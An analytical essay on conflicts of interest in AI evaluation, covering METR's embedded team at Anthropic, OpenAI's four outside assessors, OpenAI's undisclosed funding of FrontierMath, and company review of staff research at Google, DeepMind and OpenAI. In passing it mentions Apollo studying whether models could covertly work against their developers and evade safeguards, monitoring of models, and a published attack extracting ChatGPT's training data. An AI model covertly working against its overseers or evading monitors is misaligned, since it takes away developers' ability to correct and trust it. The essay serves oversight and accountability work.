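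The team's small size may limit its scope more than any of the exceptions do. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a developer like Anthropic and will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. Krell sells security services, so he has some interest in demand for larger audits, but his point about the team's size is hard to dispute. METR can probably examine a few subjects well, and its silence about the others shouldn't reassure readers.

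In March, Anthropic could veto METR's publications. Now it can only require redactions within narrow categories fixed in advance, which makes it harder for a manager to find a reason to remove an unwelcome finding after reading it. How much this protects readers depends on how narrow the categories are. A category such as "training methods" would be fixed in advance, but it could cover most of what METR would need to explain why a model misbehaves. For METR's assessment of research speed, published three weeks after the announcement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it did so heavily.

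METR may also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. In the invented hospital case, METR could write that security justified cutting only part of the paragraph. Readers still wouldn't learn about the nine weeks, but they would learn that the company had hidden something without a good reason, and they could ask the company about it. This right probably discourages bad redactions more than any other term does.

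The terms do least to address the conflict of interest over renewal. Anthropic made the arrangement voluntarily, and METR has a strong interest in keeping a position that no other evaluator has. METR says it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August, so it has enough money to continue without its place at Anthropic. But its staff came to study advanced AI systems, and donations can't replace their access to Claude's training records.

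A law could remove part of this pressure. Charnock and colleagues cite SB 315 in Illinois, which requires large developers to hire a third-party auditor every year to check whether they comply with its rules. Under such a law, a developer can't avoid outside scrutiny by dropping an auditor, although it still hires the replacement.

### Separation, exclusivity and past ties

The METR team also works in isolation from the rest of METR. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's material. Anthropic has good reason to want this, since secrets are less likely to leak when fewer people have access to them. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its public systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

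If the six team members become too friendly with their hosts or misread a document, their colleagues at METR can't find out by reading the same document. Those colleagues can still question the team's reasoning, as any reader can.

Exclusivity would protect secrets more strictly. Under the rule that Reuters described, an evaluator embedded at Anthropic could not also work at OpenAI. If the rule applied to individuals, METR could easily comply by sending different people to each company. If it applied to whole organisations, METR would have to choose one company and depend on it for inside access, and nobody could notice that one developer had a safeguard that another lacked. Separate teams seem better, since they address most of the risk of leaks and let the evaluator keep access to more than one company.

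Charnock and colleagues mention vetting and cooling-off periods among the ways to protect a developer's intellectual property. During a cooling-off period, an evaluator who has finished an assessment may not take certain jobs. If the rule bars her from joining a rival but not the company she has just assessed, it protects the company's secrets but also makes that company her most likely next employer, which gives her more reason to please it. A rule meant to protect her judgement would also have to bar her from joining the company she assessed.

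Regularly replacing evaluators addresses loyalties that develop during the work. Krell mentions that bank examiners rotate. But each replacement has to learn the systems, and Charnock and colleagues expect familiarity with those systems to be one of the main benefits of embedding. With a team of six, replacing two people at a time might be a tolerable compromise.

Ties that existed before the work began are harder to deal with. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, and other critics say METR isn't really independent of Anthropic, because both have links to the same AI safety movement. METR replies that it takes no funding from the leading developers, but the critics object mainly to shared beliefs and friendships. These could distort METR's judgement in either direction, since its staff may be inclined to trust people they know at Anthropic but also to expect that advanced AI will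 be dangerous. Excluding everyone with such ties would leave very few people who know how to do the work. Disclosing the closest ties, and keeping the people who have them away from judgements about their friends, would lose much less expertise.

### Whether access removes the conflict

Anthropic argues that embedding evaluators narrows the gap between what a company knows about its systems and what evaluators know. An evaluator with enough access doesn't have to take the company's word, so the company's interest in looking safe does less damage. But Chowdhury's remark points to the risk that the company will influence the evaluator instead of the evidence.

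Both are probably right. By Thompson's measures, a longer and closer relationship makes undue influence more likely, and few evaluators get closer to a company than by sharing its office for months. METR's investigators had already felt that pressure after six days at OpenAI. But METR does not own Anthropic's shares or sell its products, and its reputation would suffer badly if it concealed a serious danger, so its conflict is milder than the one it partly replaces. The change is worthwhile, but only while METR can publish without approval. A first-tier evaluator who needs approval still becomes dependent on the company, and readers learn much less from what she sees.

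### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI took two months longer than Anthropic to name its first evaluators. In October it dismissed three safety researchers, at least partly over their contact with an outside researcher. On 16 November it announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (which studies the behaviour of AI systems) and Goodfire (which studies their internal workings). ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as promising "deep access" and linking the programme to its commitments under the White House Accord.

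| Assessor | Subject | Main limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Four months, with approved staff contacts |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | One training run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with no publication of results on internal-only models |
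| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Written mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

thezvi calls the four subjects good choices. METR can set its own priorities within the selected training run. But OpenAI said in a footnote that the scope was narrower than METR had proposed, and the two had not agreed on the scope of a separate planned assessment of OpenAI's monitoring. None of the four subjects covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which thezvi considers the main purpose of an embedded evaluator.

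Under this arrangement, assessors can see much less than an employee can. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they talk substantively. OpenAI replied, correctly, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, but an employee who wants to report a problem without her manager finding out can't use this process, because the company has to be told first.

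Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for eight days. Apollo can look for the gap in the records, but if it can't see them, it has to ask OpenAI for confirmation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report that and explain how it limits its conclusions. The rule prevents Apollo from publishing gossip that may be wrong, but it also gives OpenAI control over claims that only its own staff can support.

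OpenAI had a new legal reason to be careful about such confirmations. In the week of the announcement, California sued the company, citing about 80 incidents, including the Hugging Face attack. A formal statement to an evaluator could become evidence in court, so OpenAI's lawyers might advise against giving one even if the engineer was right. Charnock and colleagues expect developers to worry about such legal risks and recommend setting clear procedures for them in advance.

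Goodfire has a different sort of tie to OpenAI, which considered buying it for more than $5 billion and was turned down, according to The Information. The refusal suggests that Goodfire's owners care about more than the price, but the company might receive another offer and so still has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI. thezvi thinks the engagement looks more like contract work than evaluation. Goodfire's reports are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so the conflict matters less than it would if the public relied on Goodfire to judge whether the models are safe.

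Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves the members of the assessors' teams and gives each organisation very different terms. The magazine disclosed that its parent company has sued OpenAI. Different tasks need different access, so the different terms alone prove little. The approval of individual team members is more worrying, because it lets OpenAI control which people get access as well as which organisations. OpenAI could use it to keep out someone with poor security habits, or someone who had embarrassed the company before.

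Tomek Korbak, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed, called Altman's September pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. OpenAI answered that embedded assessment has no standards yet and that it expected to deepen these relationships over time. It plans another assessment with Transluce in early 2027, which would last about eight weeks and include broader access and information on how test results affect model release decisions. This would come closer to the original promise but would still be temporary.

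## FrontierMath and OpenAI's undisclosed funding

In late 2024, people who relied on a mathematics test called FrontierMath could not take into account that OpenAI was paying for it, because Epoch AI, the nonprofit that made the test, had agreed not to reveal this. Readers of METR's and Apollo's findings about OpenAI can allow for the company's involvement, since they know it gave those groups access.

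Epoch, which studies trends in AI, announced FrontierMath in November 2024. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, more than 60 mathematicians wrote the problems, and the best models at the time could solve no more than 2% of them. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours. The model submits a short program that returns its answer, and a computer checks whether the answer is right.

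Epoch kept nearly all the problems unpublished to keep them out of models' training data. This was a good reason for secrecy, but the secrecy also made Epoch a gatekeeper, because researchers and journalists who used the scores to judge how quickly AI was improving could not rerun the test or look for faults in it. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that in June 2026, after its own review, Epoch corrected 135 faulty problems and removed 12 others, together 42% of the test.

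### The contract and the late acknowledgement

Epoch AI approached several possible funders before it reached an agreement with OpenAI. Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the terms. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. Epoch may test any company's models on them and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It also needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement.

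Epoch asked for this permission before the November announcement but did not get it in time, and the first four versions of its paper did not mention OpenAI. On 20 December OpenAI presented a new model, o3, and said it had scored 25.2% on FrontierMath. A fifth version had appeared about seven hours before the presentation. It thanked OpenAI "for their support in creating the benchmark" but did not mention that OpenAI owned the problems or could see the solutions.

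Epoch did not explain the restriction in its account of the contract. OpenAI may have had an ordinary commercial reason, since a company might not want its rivals to know which ability it is about to advertise. But the delay also helped OpenAI, because people discussed FrontierMath as a test with no ties to any developer for six weeks before OpenAI announced a record on it.

The dispute began in January 2025, when a contractor for Epoch published a post titled *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* on the forum LessWrong. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, admitted in the comments that Epoch had made a mistake, and said its contract had prevented it from disclosing the source of the money or OpenAI's access to much of the data. Epoch published the fuller terms within a week, about a month after OpenAI had announced the score.

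Epoch had a conflict of interest from the day it signed with OpenAI, because it measured the models of a company that was paying it and might pay it again. OpenAI did later commission harder problems. OpenAI also had a conflict, because it owned a test that it used to advertise its own models. Epoch did not disclose the funding until December or the ownership until January. These conflicts do not show that any score was wrong.

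*Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2024) warned about conflicts of this kind three weeks before the o3 announcement. It suggested that private evaluators publish a "Financial Incentive Statement" about their dealings with developers. Its main example was Scale AI, which sells training data to developers and also ranks their models. It does not discuss Epoch, whose tie to OpenAI was still secret.

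### What the mathematicians knew

Contributors signed non-disclosure agreements, and Epoch told them not to email about the problems or work on them in shared online editors. The contractor who wrote the LessWrong post believed that most contributors expected the questions and answers to stay fully private, with only Epoch running the test. According to the post, Epoch did not actively tell the mathematicians about OpenAI's funding on or before 20 December, and some of the paper's named authors probably did not know about it.

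Besiroglu gave a slightly different account. He said Epoch had told some mathematicians that an AI company was providing money, but had not done so systematically and had never named the company. Epoch later added that its agreement with OpenAI did not prevent it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. The contract therefore explains why Epoch did not name OpenAI, but not why it did not tell many contributors about a sponsor.

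This may have been carelessness. As the contractor suggested, the people who recruited mathematicians may not have been the ones who negotiated with OpenAI. But Epoch also had a reason to say little, since some mathematicians might have refused to take part if they had known.

In a comment on *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle*, a mathematician who had worked on the test wrote that it had been clear from the beginning, reading between the lines, that an industry sponsor was involved, and that OpenAI was an obvious guess. The mathematician drafted an email withdrawing from the project but did not send it, and later thought staying was the right decision.

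The contractor also pointed out that many people accept lower pay from a nonprofit than they would from a company like OpenAI. If so, some contributors may have given OpenAI a discount without knowing it.

### The problems and solutions OpenAI could see

A held-out set is the part of a test that the evaluator keeps from the developer. If a model does much better on the problems its developer has seen than on the held-out set, the developer's access has probably helped.

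In January 2025 Epoch gave conflicting impressions of whether it had a held-out set of problems that OpenAI had not seen. Besiroglu wrote that OpenAI had access to a large fraction of the problems and solutions, except for a held-out set. A running summary of the dispute in *bruce's Shortform* quotes Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, as saying that Epoch was still developing the set. Epoch then clarified that it was finalising 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. This safeguard therefore did not yet exist when OpenAI announced o3's score.

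FrontierMath now has four tiers of difficulty, and Tier 4 is the later, harder set. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* (2026) gives the exact division before the June corrections:

| Part of the test | Private problems | Questions OpenAI had | Solutions OpenAI had |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tiers 1–3 | 290 | 290 | 237 |
| Tier 4 | 48 | 28 | 28 |

The Tier 4 arrangement protects the test better because Epoch withheld both the questions and the solutions for 20 of the problems. Withholding only the solutions slows a company down but doesn't stop it, since it can pay its own mathematicians to solve the questions. The protection weakens once Epoch sends the questions through OpenAI's service.

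OpenAI also agreed not to train its models on the problems. Besiroglu described this as a verbal agreement, and several commenters urged him to get it in writing. One contributing mathematician doubted that a written promise would be much more reassuring, because nobody outside OpenAI could check whether the company had kept it, and companies can train on test data without noticing. Another commenter replied that a written promise would at least increase OpenAI's legal risk if a whistleblower later showed that the company had broken it. That seems right, and an honest company would have had very little to lose by signing.

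### Whether OpenAI's access distorted a score

OpenAI ran the December test of o3 itself, without Epoch's involvement. Glazer believed that OpenAI had reported the result accurately, but said Epoch could not vouch for it until Epoch had tested the model on held-out problems. *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (Meyer, 2025) quotes the AI critic Gary Marcus as calling the presentation "deliberately structured to make it look like they were closer to AGI", meaning AI at or above the human level. Marcus wanted to know whether OpenAI had trained on the problems directly or indirectly, and OpenAI had not yet answered Meyer's question about this.

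Nat McAleese, a researcher at OpenAI, said publicly later that week that OpenAI had not used FrontierMath to guide the development of o3 or its predecessor, o1. He said OpenAI had downloaded the problems long after finalising the training data, and had looked at o3's results only after choosing the final version of the model. The dates make this plausible, since one commenter thought that work on the problems had begun only around September 2024. OpenAI also had a reason to keep the problems out of its training data, because it could use them to measure its models' progress only if the models hadn't memorised them. But McAleese had a stake in the matter, and outsiders could not check his account.

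*OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, April 2025) reported a discrepancy between OpenAI's claim for o3 and later FrontierMath results. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have given the model better tools or more computing time, or used an earlier set of 180 problems instead of the later 290. None of these would mean that OpenAI had cheated, but having the problems gives a developer another advantage, because it can run the test itself, choose the conditions, and announce the result before anyone else has tried to reproduce it.

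OpenAI's headline figure could also have misled readers about how hard the problems o3 solved were. The test was famous for its hardest quarter, but about a quarter of the problems were at the level of a mathematics olympiad for school pupils, so a score of 25% could in principle have come entirely from the easiest ones. Glazer said that o3 had solved problems at all three levels of difficulty, but OpenAI's figure did not include a breakdown.

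The evidence about later models is better because Epoch tested them on held-out problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, released in 2026, solved 52% of the Tier 1–3 problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. On Tier 4 it did better on the held-out problems, solving 55% of them compared with 25% of the problems OpenAI had. Epoch found neither difference statistically significant. An earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, solved eight Tier 4 problems across two runs, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that five of these were in the held-out set. If OpenAI's models had relied on solutions the company had seen, they should have done worse on the held-out problems in every comparison.

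These comparisons would probably detect a model that had memorised the solutions, but not a small advantage. With only 53 held-out solutions in Tiers 1–3, a gap between the two groups must reach about 15 percentage points to clearly exceed what chance would produce. The comparisons also don't cover the version of o3 that OpenAI tested in December 2024. No public evidence shows that access to the problems inflated that version's score, but only OpenAI has provided direct evidence that it didn't.

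### Why some people saw a safety problem

A promise not to train on the problems did not satisfy people who worried about how fast AI was advancing. A hypothetical developer might try 12 ways of training a model to reason, test a small model trained each way on 250 hard problems, and use the best-scoring method for its next big model. It would have learned which method works without training on any of the problems. Good problems for this purpose are scarce because models already solve most of the easier ones.

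With access to the problems, OpenAI could use them to compare dozens of experiments. If Epoch alone had run the test, and only on finished models, OpenAI would have learned only each model's score. Several commenters therefore thought that giving OpenAI the problems could speed up the development of dangerous systems. Some of them suspected that contributors had meant to help build a test that would warn of dangerous abilities, but had helped OpenAI reach those abilities sooner.

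Others thought the effect was small. One commenter argued that OpenAI could have hired mathematicians to write similar problems with little delay. Another expected the benefit of better public information about AI progress to outweigh any acceleration, though he agreed that Epoch had made a mistake. Epoch had also presented FrontierMath as a measure of mathematical ability, not a safety project.

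The effect on o3 was probably negligible, if McAleese's account is accurate. It could be larger for later models, because OpenAI kept its access and McAleese spoke only about o1 and o3. But contributors had a reasonable complaint even if there was no effect. A mathematician who thinks AI is advancing too fast can reasonably refuse to write problems for an AI company, and she can't make that choice without knowing who will receive them.

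### Changes at Epoch

In January 2025 Epoch promised to tell contributors about industry funding and access to data before they take part, and to disclose both publicly. Its results pages now carry a notice that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it.

In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Funders* page listed three projects with OpenAI: the development of FrontierMath in 2024 and 2025, and, in 2026, a data audit of FrontierMath and work on a program that checks solutions to open problems. It also listed Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic among the organisations Epoch had worked with. Epoch gave amounts for most of the large donations it received, including $22.7 million from the foundation Coefficient Giving in October 2026, but not for its work with companies. Readers could therefore see that OpenAI had paid Epoch, but not how much money Epoch would lose if OpenAI stopped.

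The page also discloses that Epoch invests some of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, as part of a diversified portfolio. News that AI is advancing quickly could therefore raise the value of Epoch's savings. The page does not name the companies. The conflict is mild if the holdings are small and spread widely, but readers can't check whether they are.

Epoch negotiated better terms with xAI, which paid it to test Grok 4. Epoch signed no non-disclosure agreement, kept full editorial independence, and published Grok 4's score of 2% on Tier 4. Epoch also sells access to the programs that check solutions to a newer collection of unsolved problems, and commits on its *FrontierMath* page to granting access uniformly, "not exclusively to any entity". Uniform access removes the advantage that one developer had over the others, but it doesn't address the worry about speeding up AI, since every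 developer that pays can use the programs.

OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the original test and still uses the test in its advertising. OpenAI claimed a score of 98% on Tier 4 in its *GPT-6 Astra* announcement in September 2026.

### Agreeing on disclosure before the work begins

When a company redacts a report, readers can usually see which company did it, and often where text is missing. A clause that hides the funder leaves no visible gap, so even a careful reader of the November version of Epoch's paper would have had no reason to ask who had paid or who could see the answers.

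Epoch was also in a weak bargaining position by the time it asked to name OpenAI, because the mathematicians had done much of the work, OpenAI owned the problems, and the announcement was close. It had more leverage before signing, when it could have refused the commission or looked for another funder. Besiroglu wrote that Epoch should have made transparency with its contributors "a non-negotiable part of our agreement with OpenAI".

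An evaluator in this position needs the right, from the day it starts recruiting, to name its funder and say what the funder will own and see. If the funder has a good reason to stay anonymous for a few months, the evaluator can still tell contributors before they sign that an AI company is paying, will own their problems and will see most of the solutions. That would have given most of the people who objected to OpenAI's role enough information to decide whether to contribute.

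One commenter on LessWrong suggested that outsiders ask an organisation whether it has any undisclosed funders, and let it answer "yes", "no" or "can't reply". In November 2024 Epoch could not have truthfully answered "no", and either of the other answers would have given people reason to ask more questions before relying on FrontierMath.

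## Company review of staff research before publication

Epoch could have turned down OpenAI's contract, but researchers who work for an AI company have less room to bargain, because their employer may insist on reviewing each paper before publication and can block it. Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that AI companies have sought similar control over outside evaluators' publications.

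More is known about this kind of review at Google than at other AI companies because Google staff leaked a good deal of internal correspondence in 2020 and 2021.

### How a paper gets approved

Google reviews every paper its staff want to publish outside the company, and asks for two weeks to do so. The standard review looks for problems such as disclosed trade secrets. In 2020 Google added a second review for "sensitive topics". Insurance Journal's *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020), a reprinted Reuters story, lists dozens of these topics, including China, the oil industry, COVID-19 and bias in Google's own services. Researchers had to consult the legal, policy and public relations teams before pursuing some of them. Google told staff that "seemingly inoffensive projects raise ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues".

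Google therefore openly treated its reputation as a ground for review, alongside law and ethics. A researcher whose paper meets objections may not learn which ground was decisive. Because researchers had to consult the other teams before starting, they may also have dropped some studies before writing a draft, and outsiders cannot count those studies.

### The "Stochastic Parrots" dispute

In 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, wrote the paper *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* with the linguist Emily Bender and others. According to MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020), the draft warned that large language models use a great deal of energy, absorb racist and sexist language from data too large to check, draw research away from better approaches, and make it easy to deceive people. Google had a stake in the subject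 because its search engine relied on BERT, one of its language models.

According to Vice, the paper went to internal review on 7 October and was approved a day later. In November, a senior manager told Gebru to retract it by 27 November. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduces her account. She had told the public relations and policy teams about the paper before she wrote it, and in two months they had sent her only requests for updates. When she asked what was wrong with the paper, Google offered to have her manager read her a "privileged and confidential" document, but would not say who had written it. She replied in detail, and says Google ignored the reply. She mentions no formal way to appeal.

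Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, gave staff two reasons for the decision. He said Google had received the paper only a day before the conference deadline, and that it "ignored too much relevant research", including newer work on making models more efficient and less biased. Gebru told Google she would leave unless it met several conditions, among them giving her the exact feedback and the names of everyone it had consulted. Google said it accepted her resignation, but she says it fired her. Dean later said he was sorry for how he had handled her exit, NDTV reported, but he continued to criticise the paper.

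Google's complaint about the deadline is weak. A staff letter protesting against the decision cited internal data showing that 41% of reviews took place after the deadline. The letter was part of a campaign for Gebru, but if the figure is right, Google enforced a rule against her that it often let others break.

Dean's other reason is harder to assess. The draft had 128 references and did mention some work on smaller models and on measuring bias. Bender said she was open to adding more. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, said the company had always checked his papers for sensitive material, "never for the quality of the literature review". But in February 2021 Dean objected more specifically that the paper cited environmental data "off by close to a factor of a hundred". Gebru defended the citation. If Dean was right, the mistake was serious and the authors needed to correct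 it. That doesn't explain why they had to withdraw the whole paper, which the conference's own reviewers would still have examined.

Google probably held this paper to an unusual standard, but its commercial interest is only one possible explanation. Gebru, who is Black and had criticised Google's record on diversity, accused the company of reviewing her work differently because of her identity. Or managers may simply have been annoyed with a persistent critic.

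### Edits to papers that Google approved

Papers that Google did publish provide more direct evidence of motive. In the summer of 2020 a senior manager reviewed a study of recommendation systems, the technology that chooses what YouTube shows its users, and told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", adding that this did not mean hiding from the real challenges. The draft had warned of disinformation, discriminatory results and political polarisation. The published version says instead that such systems can promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content". The authors also removed every reference to Google's products.

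Another paper showed that language models can reveal personal data and copyrighted text from their training material. Its authors and reviewers exchanged more than 100 emails about it. Dastin and Dave (2021), in *Google pledges changes to research oversight after internal revolt*, quote an email that one author, Nicholas Carlini, sent to hundreds of colleagues. He wrote that company lawyers had required the authors to change "concerns" to "considerations" and "dangers" to "risks", and to delete the references to Google technology and the finding about copyrighted content.

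Google responded that it had no problem with the subject and that its lawyers had found some legal terms used inaccurately. This could well explain why they removed "breach", which has a legal meaning, but it does not explain well why they replaced "concerns", an ordinary word. Google still let the authors publish their finding about personal data, so the review weakened the paper without suppressing it.

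At a staff meeting in February 2021, Dean admitted that the sensitive-topics review "is and was confusing". Google promised clearer rules and a questionnaire to help researchers judge a project's risk, and said most papers would need no extra vetting.

### Tighter rules at Google DeepMind

In 2023 Google merged its Brain research group into DeepMind, its other AI laboratory. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had made it harder to publish research. *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (The Next Web, 2025) says the newspaper based its report on accounts from seven current and former DeepMind scientists. According to *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), researchers now needed several approvals, and DeepMind could hold back for six months papers on generative AI that it considered "strategic".

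DeepMind has an obvious commercial reason to review staff research before publication, since papers can help its competitors. In 2017 Google researchers published the Transformer, the design on which OpenAI built its GPT models. Márquez reports in *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* that a DeepMind researcher could not imagine the company releasing that paper now.

Two other practices the scientists alleged are harder to justify as protecting trade secrets. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* summarises their claims that DeepMind held back work showing Google's models performing worse and work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that DeepMind blocked some papers on other companies' vulnerabilities to avoid seeming "hostile".

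DeepMind said at the time that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider research community. That statement doesn't establish what happened to any particular paper. DeepMind researchers had earlier published an attack that made ChatGPT output its training data, which is some evidence against a blanket ban on exposing rivals' flaws. 404 Media reported that they told OpenAI first and published after it had patched the flaw. But DeepMind may have approved that paper under looser rules.

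The two claims, if true, suggest different motives. Hiding Gemini's weak results would help Google sell Gemini, but hiding a flaw in ChatGPT would, if anything, help its competitor OpenAI. DeepMind would therefore need another reason to hide the flaw, such as preserving its relations with OpenAI or protecting its own researchers from retaliation in kind. Whatever the reason, ChatGPT's users would not be warned about the flaw.

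Carlini had given a first-hand account a month before the newspaper's report, when he left DeepMind for Anthropic. He writes in *Career Update* (Carlini, 2025) that getting papers approved had become considerably harder over several years, and that he had managed to publish only by forcing papers through regardless of the rules. He believes that research on security flaws in AI should be open by default. He was about to join a competitor, and outsiders can't check his complaints because he chose not to describe specific papers. Unlike the newspaper's sources, though, he gave his name.

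He was optimistic about Anthropic, which he thought aimed to publish safety research and keep product work secret. But he acknowledged that he had received special treatment and did not know whether anyone else could get the same assurances. A well-known researcher can bargain for the right to publish, or leave, more easily than a junior one who needs publications to find the next job.

DeepMind's publication rules may be hurting its recruitment. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) cites figures from the firm Zeki Data on research and advanced-engineering hires at ten companies. DeepMind's share of these hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa fell from 49% in 2022–23 to 18.6% by 2025–26. Zeki's founder noted that the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules. Rivals were also offering large salaries and shares in companies about to go public,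 so it is not known how much the rules contributed.

### OpenAI's economic research

In December 2025, WIRED reported, citing four unnamed people, that OpenAI had become hesitant to publish research on the negative economic effects of AI. Tom Cunningham, an economist who had left the company in September, wrote in a farewell message that his team was caught between doing serious research and serving as a "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. At least one other member of the team also left.

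CleanTechnica (2025) reports that OpenAI said it had only expanded the team's scope. Particle.news' *OpenAI Faces Scrutiny Over Economic Research as Departures Highlight Publishing Limits*, a weak source, reports that after Cunningham left, chief strategy officer Jason Kwon wrote in a memo that OpenAI should build solutions as well as identify problems with AI.

Kwon's memo is consistent with both accounts. A company can reasonably ask its economists to study retraining as well as job losses. But if they may publish research on a problem only once they have a solution, research on the worst problems will be delayed the longest. The case against OpenAI is weaker than the case against Google, because it depends mostly on unnamed sources and one man's impression of his team, and includes nothing as specific as the edits Carlini listed.

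More economists may soon face the same tension. Hashim reported in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* (June 2026) that Chad Jones, Anton Korinek and Alex Imas had left academic posts for the Anthropic Institute and Google DeepMind. They will probably see data that no university has, but their new employers have a stake in what they conclude from it. Their willingness to speak freely may also depend on how companies treat other staff. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October warned of a "chilling" effect on their former colleagues (International Business Times UK, *OpenAI Fires Three AI Safety Researchers*, 2026).

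### What a blocked paper shows

A company that blocks an embarrassing paper may do so because the paper is wrong or would help attackers. Authors aren't neutral either, since their careers depend on publishing. Those who feel wronged are also more likely to contact a journalist than those whose papers were approved. Google's researchers published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the year before the Gebru dispute, according to Dean, and the public heard about only a handful of conflicts.

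Written reasons would help separate good motives from bad ones, as long as the reviewer wrote them before anyone complained. Google had a written document about Gebru's paper. It would support Dean's account if it made the same criticisms of the paper's coverage of the literature that he later made in public, and Gebru's if it mainly discussed the effect on Google's products.

It would also help to compare blocked papers with similar ones that the company approved. Suppose a company reviews 40 papers comparing its model with a rival's, and half of them favour its own model. It approves 18 of the 20 favourable papers (90%) and 8 of the 20 unfavourable ones (40%). Safety could explain part of this gap if 6 of the blocked unfavourable papers described attacks that readers could copy and none of the other papers did. Without those 6, the company approved 8 of 14 unfavourable papers, or 57%. Safety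 can't explain the rest of the gap, although the quality of the papers still might. Only the company has the records needed for this calculation.

A reviewer with no product role, and ideally no shares in the company, could read a disputed draft without knowing what the company had decided. If she would have blocked it too, the company's interest probably made no difference to the decision.

Le Roux and the data on late reviews provide some evidence of the second kind in the "Stochastic Parrots" case, but Google kept the written feedback confidential. The public has almost no evidence of any kind about DeepMind and OpenAI, so the reports justify asking for records but don't prove that either company hid findings out of self-interest.

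### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to give authors written reasons for the company's objections. Google staff asked for more in 2020, when they demanded a transparent account of who had decided against the paper, according to VentureBeat. Naming reviewers could expose them to harassment and make them less frank, but a company could disclose each reviewer's department without the name. Authors would then know whether an objection came from security or from public relations. Lawyers will resist written reasons because a plaintiff might later obtain them, and some reviewers will write as little as possible.

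A right of appeal would have given Gebru somewhere to send her reply. An appeal works only if the person hearing it understands the research and doesn't report to the manager who blocked the paper. Appeals also take time, and Google's process was already slow enough to produce those 100 emails. Dean warned that "too many checks and balances can become cumbersome".

Time limits on embargoes can reduce delays in publication. A paper about a model's weakness is much less useful after the company has replaced the model. A company could let each embargo lapse after, say, three months unless a reviewer renews it and gives a reason. Some dangers last longer than that, so the rule needs an exception for them, but managers may overuse it. A strict limit might also lead a company to reject papers it would otherwise have delayed.

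Separating safety review from communications review would reduce the conflict of interest more than any other change. Safety reviewers would decide whether a paper contains details that could help an attacker, and could require their removal. Communications staff could correct factual errors about a product and prepare answers for the press, but couldn't change the findings or the tone. Under this rule, nobody could have demanded a positive tone in the recommendation study. The company would lose the chance to soften bad news about itself, and would sometimes have to defend a product against a paper by its own staff. Lawyers fit neither group neatly, since they can have good reasons to change a word like "breach". They could keep the power to change terms with a legal meaning and only comment on the rest.

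## Coefficient Giving and admission to private AI safety networks

Researchers who leave an AI company are no longer subject to its publication review, but they still need funding. Outside companies and governments, their most likely funder is Coefficient Giving, a grantmaking organisation called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and her husband, Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook.

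Coefficient has an indirect say in who sees closed safety information, although it doesn't control any company's records. Safety researchers exchange unpublished work informally with people they trust, as Ryan Greenblatt and OpenAI's Mikita Balesni did with a draft proposal in the summer of 2026. Coefficient pays for some of the programmes through which newcomers meet these researchers, and for some of the organisations that companies invite in.

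### Coefficient's share of the money

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and starting organisations) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. It expected these commitments to pass $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone.

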